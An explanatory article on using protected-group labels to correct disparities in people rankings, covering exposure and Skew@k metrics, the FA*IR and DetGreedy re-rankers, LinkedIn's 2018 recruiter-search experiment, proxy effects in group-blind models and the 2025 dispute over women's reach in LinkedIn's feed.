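# Using protected-group data to correct disparities in rankings: when it is justified and how to monitor side effects

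## How rankings disadvantage groups, and where group data can enter

Search engines, hiring platforms and social media feeds rank people as well as documents. A recruiter searching a professional network might get a ranked list of accountants, and a homeowner with a leak might get a ranked list of plumbers. Most searchers look only at the first few names, so a small bias in the order can make a group lose much of its visibility, and with it interviews, customers or readers.

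One remedy is to use data about the group to adjust the ranking. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as sex, race, age or disability. A group label records a person's protected group, which the person may have declared or a program may have guessed, for instance from a first name. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when a platform should let these labels affect a ranking. They also worry about side effects, the unintended changes that a correction causes for people inside or outside the group. The best evidence on these questions comes from hiring search.

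### How a platform ranks people

Running the best model on every member for every search would take too much computation on a platform with hundreds of millions of members. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution. A method that needs little computation first retrieves a pool of candidates, much larger than the final list but much smaller than the membership. A more computationally demanding model then scores the people in the pool, and the platform sorts them by score.

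LinkedIn's people and job search works this way. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval step that compares a query with up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps the best 1,000. A small language model then scores the top 250, or an average of 130 at busy times to save computing power. This model learned from relevance grades assigned by a larger language model and from logs of what members did with earlier results, such as opening a profile, sending a message or asking to connect.

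Disadvantage can arise at either step. Someone missed at retrieval gets no score, and later reordering cannot bring that person back. Researchers usually model this as a cut-off. For instance, *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) assumes that a searcher's chance of examining an item depends on its rank down to some position and is zero below it.

### Attention and exposure

It is hard to show that position itself draws attention, because names at the top get more clicks partly because a good ranker puts better matches there. To separate the two effects, Thumbtack, a marketplace for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, swapped a random pair of neighbours in some of its search results and compared how often customers contacted them. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) reports that this work confirmed that order matters, and that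 two successive ranking models that corrected for position bias improved results across the marketplace. Thumbtack's ordinary search logs also suggested an effect of position. Even when customers had scrolled past all the professionals being compared, contacts fell more sharply with rank than one of the company's own estimates of quality did.

Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, used old experiments at LinkedIn instead. Some of these had changed the order of the "People You May Know" list for reasons unrelated to the viewer's interest in the person shown, so a change in invitations had to come from position. The researchers found robust position effects for that list and for advertisements in the LinkedIn feed. Their model assumes that moving one position has the same effect anywhere on the list,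 so the estimates are averages and don't show how much each position matters near the top.

*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines position bias as the share of users who examine a given position. Exposure is the expected attention that a position receives, and it falls with rank. To calculate it one needs a number for each position, and the common choice is

weight at rank r = 1 / log2(1 + r)

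Search engineers already used this weight in discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for the quality of a ranked list. First place gets 1, second .63, third .50, fifth .39 and tenth .29. The formula is a convention, and real searchers may stop sooner or read further. Assumptions about how far they read can change whether a ranking counts as fair. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) examines 412 lists from a résumé search engine, each at least 100 names long. The more results a user views, the more likely the ranking is to count as fair, and every ranking counts as fair for a user who views all the results.

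If scores are accurate estimates of relevance, sorting by them gives the searcher the most useful list, as long as attention falls with rank. But attention is scarce, and sorting ignores how it is divided among the people listed. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate this with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance .80, .79 and .78, where .80 means that 80% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Three women have .77, .76 and .75. The group averages differ by only .03, yet the men take the top three places. The paper reports a 30% loss of exposure for the women, but its own weights give average exposures of .71 for the men and .39 for the women, a loss of 45%.

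A ranker can score well overall on ordinary quality measures and still consistently demote one group, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out.

### An example list and Skew@k

Take a search that returns ten candidates, six men and four women. Sorted by score, they come out like this:

| Rank | Sex | Score | Exposure weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | .95 | 1.000 |
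| 2 | Man | .93 | .631 |
| 3 | Man | .91 | .500 |
| 4 | Man | .90 | .431 |
| 5 | Woman | .89 | .387 |
| 6 | Man | .88 | .356 |
| 7 | Woman | .87 | .333 |
| 8 | Woman | .86 | .315 |
| 9 | Man | .80 | .301 |
| 10 | Woman | .79 | .289 |

The men's average score is .895 and the women's is .853, a difference of under 5%. Average exposure is .536 for the men and .331 for the women, so the women get about 38% less. The highest-ranked woman scores only .01 below the man just above her, but men hold the top four places, which carry more than half of the total exposure. The exposure gap would disappear if a recruiter read all ten profiles with equal care, and the women would get no exposure if the recruiter stopped after four.

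A simpler measure counts heads near the top. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who worked at LinkedIn, define it as

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k results / group's target share)

The target share comes from the target distribution, the share of places each group is meant to have. Somebody has to choose it. A platform might take the mix of people who match the search, the mix in some wider population, or a figure that a law or a voluntary commitment lays down. In the example the target for women is 40%, their share of the pool. The top five contains one woman, or 20%, so women's Skew@5 is ln(0.2/0.4) = -0.69. For men it is ln(0.8/0.6) = +0.29. Zero is on target, and the logarithm makes half the target and double the target equally far from it. (The worked example that Geyik and colleagues print is also half of target,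 but they give -0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

Skew@k varies a lot with k. On the same list, women's skew is -0.88 in the top six and -0.06 in the top eight. It has no finite value in the top four, which contains no women, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Skew@5 would also stay the same if the one woman in the top five ranked first instead of fifth, which is a reason to calculate exposure too.

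Real gaps can be large. A 2018 experiment on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters used the mix of matching candidates as the target. Under the uncorrected ranking, only 33% of searches gave representative results. The worse-off gender's skew in the top 100 averaged -0.259, or roughly 77% of its target share.

### Where a disparity comes from

A negative skew shows that a group falls short of its target, but not why. One possible reason is bias in the outcomes used for training. If recruiters used to pass over women with the same experience as the men they contacted, a model that learns from those contacts will score women lower. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias* (2023) simulates this by adding a bias against one group to the training data. The trained ranker placed relevant members of that group lower, the other group gained, and the ranking as a whole got worse. Position can make the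 disparity worse over time. An item that ranks higher by luck gets more clicks, which become training data, and Friedberg and colleagues note that the advantage can compound with each model update.

Features can also measure one group less accurately than another. An employer wants to know whether a candidate can do the job, but the ranker has only job titles, dates and credentials. Suppose a gap in the dates means lost practice for some candidates and a year of parental leave for others. A ranker that treats all gaps the same will understate the parents' ability.

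In other cases the features are accurate and the unfairness came earlier. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of American housing policy, which kept Black families out of wealthier neighbourhoods and left them in places with less investment in schools. The resulting differences in education on résumés decades later are real, but they reflect differences in opportunity rather than talent.

Some differences in the pool have no such history, or none that anyone can identify. For example, more of the men who match a particular search may happen to know the right software. Chance also plays a part, especially in short lists. Shuffling the ten names in the example at random would put at most one woman in the top five about 26% of the time, so a single list like this is weak evidence of anything. A shortfall across thousands of searches is much harder to explain by chance.

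Telling these causes apart is difficult even with good records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates and 14.6% of the shortlist, a skew of about -0.61 if the shortlist is treated as the top k. The make-up of the pool, the filtering software or the discretion of the agency's analysts could have produced these gaps. The data are not enough to separate these causes, partly because they omit qualifications and the analysts' search terms.

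An experiment can at least isolate the ranker's response to demographic cues. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) describes a design that holds every competitor's score fixed, changes only the demographic presentation of one profile, and measures how far that profile moves in the ranking. Similar tests have had mixed results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, cites work in which small demographic changes shifted rankings, and a study of 30,384 evaluations that found gender and race effects near zero. A near-zero effect shows that the ranker isn't reacting to the demographic cue itself. It doesn't rule out disadvantage from poor measurement or unequal schooling, because details such as employment gaps and degrees are the same in both versions of the profile.

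The cause of a disparity affects whether correcting it is justified. If biased training data lowered every woman's score in the example by .035, adding .035 back puts two women in the top five, which meets the target. The new order is also more accurate, so the recruiter benefits too. If the original scores were right, putting two women in the top five means placing a woman who scores .87 above a man who scores .90, with a small expected loss for the recruiter and a more noticeable one for the man. The correction then needs a justification other than accuracy, such as unfairness in the opportunities that produced the scores. Without such unfairness, the case for it is weaker still.

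The cause of a disparity also determines which corrections could work. If the scores are biased, allocating exposure in proportion to them does not produce a fair result. Reordering a list does not help people who never reached it. Candidates aged 55 and over, for example, make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but are effectively absent from the agency's records, although Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that data cleaning may have removed them.

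### Three uses of group data

A platform can bring in group labels at three different points, and an objection to one use is often no objection to another.

Measurement use means using the labels only to find out whether a disparity exists. The Barcelona audit, for example, compared shortlisting rates by candidates' declared sex and did not change any candidate's place. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) sets out what regular monitoring of this kind could track in hiring: each group's share of the pool, its exposure, its share of the top places, and its success rate, both among all candidates and among the qualified. These measurements require labels from some source, and gaps in the labels weaken the results. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked gender.

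When building a model, engineers can use group labels to design or train a ranker that does not take those labels as input when it ranks. For example, they might give more weight to the past hiring records of successful women, then train the model to rank candidates on skills and experience alone.

Using group data at ranking time goes further, because a person's own label helps decide their position. Geyik and colleagues describe how LinkedIn's recruiter search did this. The system inferred the gender of the candidates who matched a search and counted how many there were of each. After the model had scored everyone, it re-ranked the list so that the gender mix of the top results followed that of all the matches. Under such a rule, a woman in the example could move from fifth place to third when a man with the same score would not.

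Ranking that includes this last use is group-aware, and ranking without it is group-blind. The term "group-blind" can mislead, since engineers may well have used group labels to build the ranker. A group-blind ranker can also still respond to sex through a proxy, a feature such as a first name that carries information about sex.

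## How group labels are used to correct a ranking

A platform that uses group labels at ranking time needs a rule for how they affect positions. Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons why LinkedIn applied its rule after scoring. The same re-ranker works with any scoring model, and it can run after other late changes, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. Re-ranking rules differ in how large a shortfall in a group's representation they allow, and in whether they measure it by places in the ranking or by the attention those places receive.

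### FA\*IR: a minimum count at each rank

The rule in *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) changes a list only when chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The platform names a protected group and a minimum share, p. A statistical test compares the list with one filled by tossing a weighted coin at each rank, where the coin picks the protected group with probability p. The list fails at any rank k where the coin would put that few protected candidates, or fewer, in the top k no more than 10% of the time.

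Suppose women are the protected group and p is 40%. The coin gives the first four places to men 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power), so a list with four men at the top passes. It gives the first five places to men 7.8% of the time, so a list needs at least one woman by rank 5. By the same calculation, the list needs a second woman by rank 9 and a third by rank 12.

The algorithm sorts the protected candidates into one queue and everyone else into another, each in order of score. It fills each place with the best remaining candidate from either queue, unless the list needs another protected candidate to meet the minimum at that place. In that case, it takes the best remaining protected candidate. Zehlike and colleagues' main measure of quality is the largest gap in score between a person left out and a lower-scoring person included. They proved that no other list that meets the minimums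 and keeps each group in score order does better on this measure.

The example list of six men and four women passes at 40%, because its first woman is fifth and its third is eighth. FA\*IR returns it unchanged, although women's Skew@5 is -0.69. At 50% the rule requires a woman by rank 4, so FA\*IR swaps the woman who scores .89 with the man who scores .90 and leaves everyone else in place. On XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, a search for economists returned a woman in first place followed by nine men, although women held 27% of the top 40 places. That list fails the 40% test at rank 9.

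Testing at every rank gives a fair list more chances to fail. A ten-place list built with the 40% coin would fail at some rank about 11% of the time, and longer lists would fail more often. Zehlike and colleagues therefore require stronger evidence to fail a list at any rank. For a list of 1,000 places with p at 40%, they lower the significance threshold at each rank from 10% to about 1%. Their first version of this adjustment did not work for very short lists with a low minimum share. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) corrects this.

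With the coin, the chance of picking a woman also stays the same however many women have already been picked, as if the pool never ran down. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool. In the example, 15 of the 210 ways to arrange four women among ten places (7.1%) leave the top four to men, so the list now fails at rank 4. It still fails after allowing for tests at all ten ranks, because a random order would do this badly at some rank only 9.0% of the time. The difference between the two tests matters most when the list is a large part of the pool. They start to give different results once the top k exceeds about 10% of the candidates, so they would nearly always agree for a search with thousands of matches and a first page of 25.

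Neither test can establish that a ranking is biased. Zehlike and colleagues expect users of their method to already know that the original order rests on inappropriate grounds, and to supply p. The rule also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so the best remaining woman would still get the place if she scored .20 instead of .89. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that such minimum-share constraints include no notion of merit.

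### DetGreedy: a floor and a ceiling

Geyik and colleagues chose a rule with no allowance for luck, partly because it is easier to explain than a significance test. Their re-ranker, DetGreedy, tries to keep each group's count in the top k close to its target share p at every k:

p × k rounded down ≤ group's count in the top k ≤ p × k rounded up

At each rank, the algorithm first checks whether any group would fall below its minimum. If so, the best candidate from such a group gets the place. If not, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group still under its maximum. With a 40% target for women, the example list changes like this:

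| Rank | Women allowed in top k | Men allowed in top k | Placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Man, .95 | Higher score |
| 2 | 0–1 | 1–2 | Man, .93 | Higher score |
| 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | Woman, .89 | Women below minimum |
| 4 | 1–2 | 2–3 | Man, .91 | Higher score |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman, .87 | Women below minimum |
| 6 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Man, .90 | Higher score |
| 7 | 2–3 | 4–5 | Man, .88 | Higher score |
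| 8 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Woman, .86 | Women below minimum |
| 9 | 3–4 | 5–6 | Man, .80 | Higher score |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | Woman, .79 | Women below minimum |

The top five now contain two women, so women's Skew@5 is zero. If the scores are accurate, the recruiter loses very little. Discounted cumulative gain, calculated here by multiplying each score by the exposure weight of its rank and adding the results, falls by less than 0.1%.

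Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for attributes with up to three groups, provided that each group has enough candidates. With four or more groups, it can fail to do so. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% and two have targets of 10%, and the best candidates from the small groups take the first two places. At rank 3, both large groups are due a place, but only one is available. This limit matters for race and for combinations of gender and age, which can have four or more groups. The same paper includes another algorithm, DetConstSort, which can revise earlier placements and provably meets the minimums for any number of groups. In simulations, it produced somewhat less useful lists than DetGreedy.

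### Equalising exposure instead of counts

The top five now match the target, but average exposure is .373 for women and .509 for men. The correction has reduced the women's shortfall from 38% to 27%. The gap remains partly because the target covers only the number of women in the top five, not their order. The two women are third and fifth, so they hold 40% of the places but only 30% of the exposure. The gap also remains because DetGreedy rounds targets, which lets a group fall a fraction of a person short. Men have the higher scores, so the rounding favors them every time. Women reach their exact target only at ranks 5 and 10.

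Singh and Joachims put exposure into the problem directly. Their method does not look for one order. It looks for the probability that each person should appear at each rank, which for ten people means 100 unknowns. Three steps follow:

1. Find the probabilities that give the searcher the highest expected usefulness, subject to the women's average exposure equalling the men's. Each person's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each rank's. All these conditions are linear, so a standard optimisation method called linear programming solves the problem exactly.
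2. Split the table of probabilities into a weighted mix of ordinary rankings. A mathematical theorem guarantees that such a mix exists.
3. Draw one ranking from the mix for each searcher. Singh and Joachims suggest basing the draw on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

For the example list, one best solution uses two rankings. About 98% of searchers would see this order: .95 man, .89 woman, .87 woman, .93 man, .86 woman, .91 man, .90 man, .88 man, .79 woman, .80 man. For the other 2%, the man who scores .93 and the woman who scores .87 trade places. This gives both groups the same average exposure, but it puts three women in the top five, which is above the 40% target and gives a Skew@5 of +0.41. The list becomes about 0.4% less useful, a small loss but several times the loss under DetGreedy. So a platform that reports Skew@5 and one that reports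 exposure could disagree about which of these lists is fair.

In Singh and Joachims' example of six applicants, giving men and women equal exposure lowers the ranking's usefulness by about 0.4%. The loss is this small only because the applicants' scores are close. Singh and Joachims then consider a case where relevance is around .80 for the men and .01 to .03 for the women. The constraint depends only on group membership, so the corrected ranking would be the same as before, with someone irrelevant in roughly every second place.

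Exposure can instead be proportional to each group's average relevance. In the ten-person example, the women's average score is 95% of the men's, so they would get 95% of the men's average exposure instead of 62%. Singh and Joachims call this a "disparate treatment" constraint and a similar constraint on expected clicks "disparate impact", but neither term has its legal meaning here. Sometimes no ranking can satisfy the proportional rule. With three men and three women, the men can get at most about 1.8 times the women's average exposure, even if they are all ranked first, so the rule could not be met if their average relevance were three times the women's.

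These guarantees hold only on average. A searcher sees a single ranking, which may favour either group, whereas FA\*IR and DetGreedy apply their limits to every list. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) classify fair-ranking methods by this difference and point out that both kinds rely on accurate group labels. The method also requires a lot of computation, with a million unknowns for a search with 1,000 candidates, and Geyik and colleagues judged it impractical for a live search engine that has to respond quickly.

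### Why adjusting scores is not enough

A simpler correction would be to train a model whose scores balance usefulness and fairness, perhaps with each person's group as an input, and then sort by score. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that this approach sometimes cannot reach the best available balance, even with unlimited training data.

When everyone in a group is equally relevant, a score that depends only on relevance and group gives every man one value and every woman another. Sorting by that score puts all the men above all the women, or the reverse, when a fairer list would mix them. Adding random noise to the scores does not solve the problem in general, because fairness depends on who else is in the list, and a score assigned to one person at a time cannot take that into account. A bonus of .035 for every woman is enough to correct the top five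 of the example list, but it would overshoot in a search where women already held their share of the top places. A re-ranker can take the others into account because it fills each place based on who is already ranked above it.

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian also tested how much this matters on artificial lists of eight items, short enough to check every possible order. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in average exposure weighted by relevance. The best possible scoring rule fell well short of the best orders. A re-ranker that fills one place at a time, much as DetGreedy does, came close when usefulness had more weight than fairness. Beam search, which keeps several partly built lists and drops the worst, came closer still, especially when fairness had more weight. On lists of ten drawn from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, both re-rankers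 matched or beat a trained scoring model except when fairness had more than 80% of the weight. The result strengthens the case for re-ranking, but the re-rankers still need good estimates of relevance. If a model underrates every woman, they will work from the wrong scores.

### Choosing the target

None of these methods can determine what share a group should have. DetGreedy takes the target share as an input, and different sources for that target correspond to different ideas of fairness.

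LinkedIn's target is the gender mix of everyone who matched the search. Geyik and colleagues relate this target to equal opportunity, the principle that a qualified person's chance of a good outcome should not depend on their group. In the corrected example list, two of the four women and three of the six men are in the top five, which is half of each group. Before the correction, one of the four women and four of the six men were in the top five. The target corresponds only roughly to equal opportunity because it treats everyone who fits the search as equally qualified and ignores the differences in their scores.

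Another possible target is the mix among all candidates, qualified or not. This corresponds to demographic parity, which requires each group to have the same chance of reaching the top whatever its members' qualifications. Suppose the ten people who match the search come from 100 members in the same occupation, 50 of them women. The target becomes 50%, and DetGreedy alternates men and women until the women run out. The woman who scores .79 is now eighth, above a man who scores .88. But if only 20 of the 100 members were women, the 20% target would work against them. To keep enough men in the top eight, DetGreedy would place the man who scores .80 above the woman who scores .86. FA\*IR would not do this, because it sets only a minimum for the protected group.

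Targets taken from the wider population, a law or a voluntary commitment match neither criterion. Zehlike and colleagues mention a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in United States federal agencies, and a Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts. Such targets make sense if unfair barriers shaped the pool of qualified people, but they can require more members of a group than the pool contains. For example, if four of ten matches are women, no re-ranking can make the full list half women.

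*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a recruiter who gets a list of 80 men and 20 women. If women are 20% of the people who have the required skills, an accurate model that treats everyone alike might produce this list. Someone who thinks women faced barriers to acquiring those skills, or that the requirements are too narrow, may want more than 20%. People can therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about the target. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues observe that going above 20% means treating women differently because of their gender. Holding every page of results to 20% also means this, because the re-ranker needs each person's gender label to decide who moves.

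The definition of "qualified" can bias the target in a way that the results don't show. Suppose six women and six men could do the job equally well, but the recruiter filters out anyone with an employment gap, which removes two women who took parental leave. The pool is now 40% women, so the target is 40%. DetGreedy meets it, and Skew@k is zero because it uses the same target. The correction has repaired any bias in how the model ordered the remaining ten candidates, but the two women are still missing from the list, and the target is 10 percentage points too low.

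### LinkedIn's 2018 test

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiter search users. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the others saw lists sorted by a model that predicted successful hires. The search system scores candidates in two rounds and cuts the list after the first, so LinkedIn re-ranked candidates in both rounds.

| | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
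|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | -0.259 | -0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | no significant change (within 1%) |
| Messages accepted | baseline | no significant change (within 1%) |

MinSkew@100 is the skew of whichever gender is worse off in the top 100. After the test, LinkedIn extended the correction to all users of the tool worldwide.

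The improvement in representation is large, but the first row needs careful interpretation. Results count as representative if each gender meets its rounded-down minimum at every rank. DetGreedy enforces this same condition, so a big rise mainly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. Only about 30% of random orders of the ten people in the example would meet the condition, so a starting figure of 33% does not mean that two thirds of searches were biased. MinSkew is better evidence of a real problem, though chance also pushes it below zero. A random top 100 from a large, evenly split pool would average about -0.09, compared with the -0.259 that LinkedIn measured. MinSkew also uses the worse-off gender in each search, so it does not show how often that gender was women.

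The message counts suggest that recruiters found the new lists about as useful as the old ones. They are weak evidence of how the change affected candidates, because if recruiters tend to send a fixed number of messages, the total will stay the same whoever appears at the top. The published results do not break messages down by gender, so they do not show whether women heard from more recruiters. They also do not report interviews, hires, exposure, or which individuals moved down.

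The experiment also covered only gender. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) examined both gender and race, and found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a more general policy that LinkedIn had by 2023. Its default standard of fairness for rankings of people is predictive parity, which replaced a corrected gender mix. Under predictive parity, candidates with the same score should turn out equally suitable on average, whatever their group. If a model fails this test, engineers first look for the cause and for remedies that don't use demographic data, and use group labels only as a last resort. LinkedIn puts re-ranking to match the mix of qualified candidates in a separate category, "product equity", for changes meant to make outcomes more equal. The company thinks such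 changes need their own research and oversight, because engineers working on a model usually don't know enough about its social context to choose the target. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that predictive parity alone may preserve existing inequalities, and call this a conscious choice.

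## Why removing group labels does not make a ranker neutral

Leaving sex out of a ranker's inputs often does not stop sex from affecting the ranking, because other details on a profile carry much of the same information.

### How a ranker picks up group membership

Suppose recruiters used to contact women less often than equally qualified men, and a platform trains a ranker on those contacts without recording anyone's sex. Women's first names predict fewer contacts, so the trained ranker gives candidates with those names lower scores. The platform notices and deletes names. But women's profiles also differ from men's, on average, in degree subjects, sports, career gaps and the wording of summaries, and these differences predict fewer contacts too. When the platform retrains the ranker, those features take on much of the effect that names had, even though nobody designed the ranker to infer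 sex and no single feature has to reveal it.

Features redundantly encode a protected attribute when together they carry the same information as the attribute. For example, if 25 details each appear on 60% of women's profiles and 40% of men's, guessing someone's sex from one detail is right 60% of the time. If the details vary independently within each sex, guessing from the number of details in a profile is right 85% of the time. Deleting one detail lowers this to 84%. Real features overlap, so 25 of them would reveal less, but the overlap also makes losing any one of them matter less.

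Deleting every feature that differs between men and women isn't practical, because a feature such as years of experience may differ by sex and still help predict who can do the job.

### Training with labels and ranking without them

Engineers can instead use group labels only while building the model, which can make a ranker's results more equal without using a person's own sex as an input to their score. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. They argue that these methods bring back unequal treatment through proxies, and are less accurate than a rule that uses sex openly.

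They start with the extreme case, where the other features reveal sex perfectly. Any rule that uses sex can then be rewritten as a rule that first works out sex from those features and then does the same thing. Every candidate gets the same result as before, so Lipton and colleagues think the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect. (United States law can treat the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment.)

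More often, features reveal sex only partly. Training can then narrow the gap only by rewarding features more common among women, whether or not they matter for the job. This helps people whose features resemble those of a typical woman, including some men, and can harm women whose features don't.

For example, suppose that in the list of six men and four women, three of the women and one of the men mention yoga as an interest, but the highest-scoring woman doesn't. The men's average score is .0425 higher than the women's. A group-blind model can close this gap by adding .073 to the score of anyone who mentions yoga, while a group-aware rule can do so by adding .0425 to every woman's score.

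| Candidate | Score | Lists yoga | Original rank | Rank with yoga bonus | Rank with bonus for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | .95 | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Man | .93 | No | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Man | .91 | No | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Man | .90 | No | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Woman | .89 | No | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Man | .88 | Yes | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Woman | .87 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Woman | .86 | Yes | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Man | .80 | No | 9 | 10 | 10 |
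| Woman | .79 | Yes | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The yoga bonus and the bonus for women both put two women in the top five, so women's Skew@5 is zero with either. But the yoga bonus moves the highest-scoring woman from fifth to eighth and a man from sixth to first. If the original scores were accurate, the list loses about 1.2% of its discounted cumulative gain with the yoga bonus and 0.3% with the bonus for women. If the scores were biased against all the women, the yoga bonus does not correct the bias against the woman who scores .89.

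Lipton and colleagues tested a published method of this kind on simulated hiring data. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. The method nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair, but it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired.

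They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features revealed gender only weakly. Given one random woman and one random man, a model could tell which was which 59% of the time. The correction turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of these were women whose other features looked more typical of men. Five is a small number in a test set of roughly 4,500, and the bias was artificial, but the result shows that this harm can occur without strong proxies.

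*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a correction like this affects incentives. It favours applicants from fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants from male-dominated fields, such as machine learning, including the women who entered them.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given acceptance rate in each group, the most accurate rule accepts the people with the highest predicted chance of success within each group. This means using a separate cut-off for each group, which requires labels at the time of the decision. With separate cut-offs on the admissions data, women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of men's to 78.3%. The method without labels reached 77.6% at the same accuracy and could not go higher. Separate cut-offs could bring the rates almost level while losing less than one percentage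 point of accuracy. DetGreedy has the same advantage in a ranking, because whenever it picks a woman, it picks the best one remaining. However, the proof assumes perfect knowledge of each person's chances and measures accuracy against recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, the most accurate rule partly reproduces the bias.

Group-blind ranking has the advantage of treating people with identical records alike, whether or not the platform has recorded their sex correctly. A man and a woman with the same record tie under the yoga bonus but get different scores under the bonus for women. This guarantee covers only people whose records match in every detail, including hobbies and degree subjects. The better those details reveal sex, the fewer pairs of men and women have matching records, and if they reveal it perfectly, no such pairs exist. The yoga bonus can also put a woman who scores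 .87 above one who scores .89 because of a hobby. Treating identical records alike is a more convincing defense of group-blind ranking when every feature in the model is relevant to the job.

### The dispute over LinkedIn's feed

In 2025, some women who posted regularly on LinkedIn noticed that fewer people were seeing their posts. Two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same content as them. The women had more than 150,000 followers between them, and the men had about 9,400. According to Davis (2025), in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*, Gallop's post reached 801 people, while the same post by one of the men reached 10,408.

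Other women then changed the gender on their own profiles, with mixed results. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) reports that Lucy Ferguson also changed her name to Luke, and that her impressions (how often her posts appeared on someone's screen) rose 818%. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported reaching 220% more people. The writer Cass Cooper, who is Black, saw her visibility fall, and thought this was because her profile now presented her as a Black man. *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (Sifted, 2025) reports that some women saw no change, and that some men who switched to female lost engagement while others saw little difference.

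LinkedIn replied that its feed does not use age, race or gender as a signal. According to Social Media Today, Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, said its teams had tested a number of the posts and found that gender and pronouns did not influence who saw them. LinkedIn told Davis that it uses demographic data only for testing, which is a form of measurement.

LinkedIn and the women could both be right, because the company described the ranker's inputs and the women described its results. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects posts from outside a member's network. Its text input includes the author's name, headline, company, industry and job title, the text of the post, and measures of its popularity. Gender is not among these inputs, but a name such as "Lucy" or "Luke"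 can indicate it. The model learned from records of which posts members had engaged with.

The next stage ranks posts by how likely a member is to click, like, comment or share (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*). Popularity is an important input here too. If readers respond less to a post because a woman wrote it, the ranker shows the post to fewer people, even though the ranker has no record of the author's gender. LinkedIn has since added a model that matches posts to a summary of each member's profile. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, lists job title, industry, seniority and education among the factors it uses, and all of these can differ between men and women. These are plausible routes for bias, but none of these sources measures whether women lose reach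 through them.

Proxies cannot easily explain every report. Chelsea Ranger told Sifted that she changed her gender setting but kept her name, pronouns and photograph, and that her impressions rose 914% in two weeks. If LinkedIn's account is correct, something other than the setting must have caused the increase.

Trials like these can't show what caused a change in reach, because they compare one person's posts at different times without a control group. Reach also varies from post to post, and several women ran their trials because their reach had recently dropped, so some recovery was likely whatever they changed. People who see a large jump are probably more likely to write about it, and a post about a popular controversy can attract readers because of its topic. Competition also changes over time, and LinkedIn told Davis that posting had risen 15% in a year and comments 24%.

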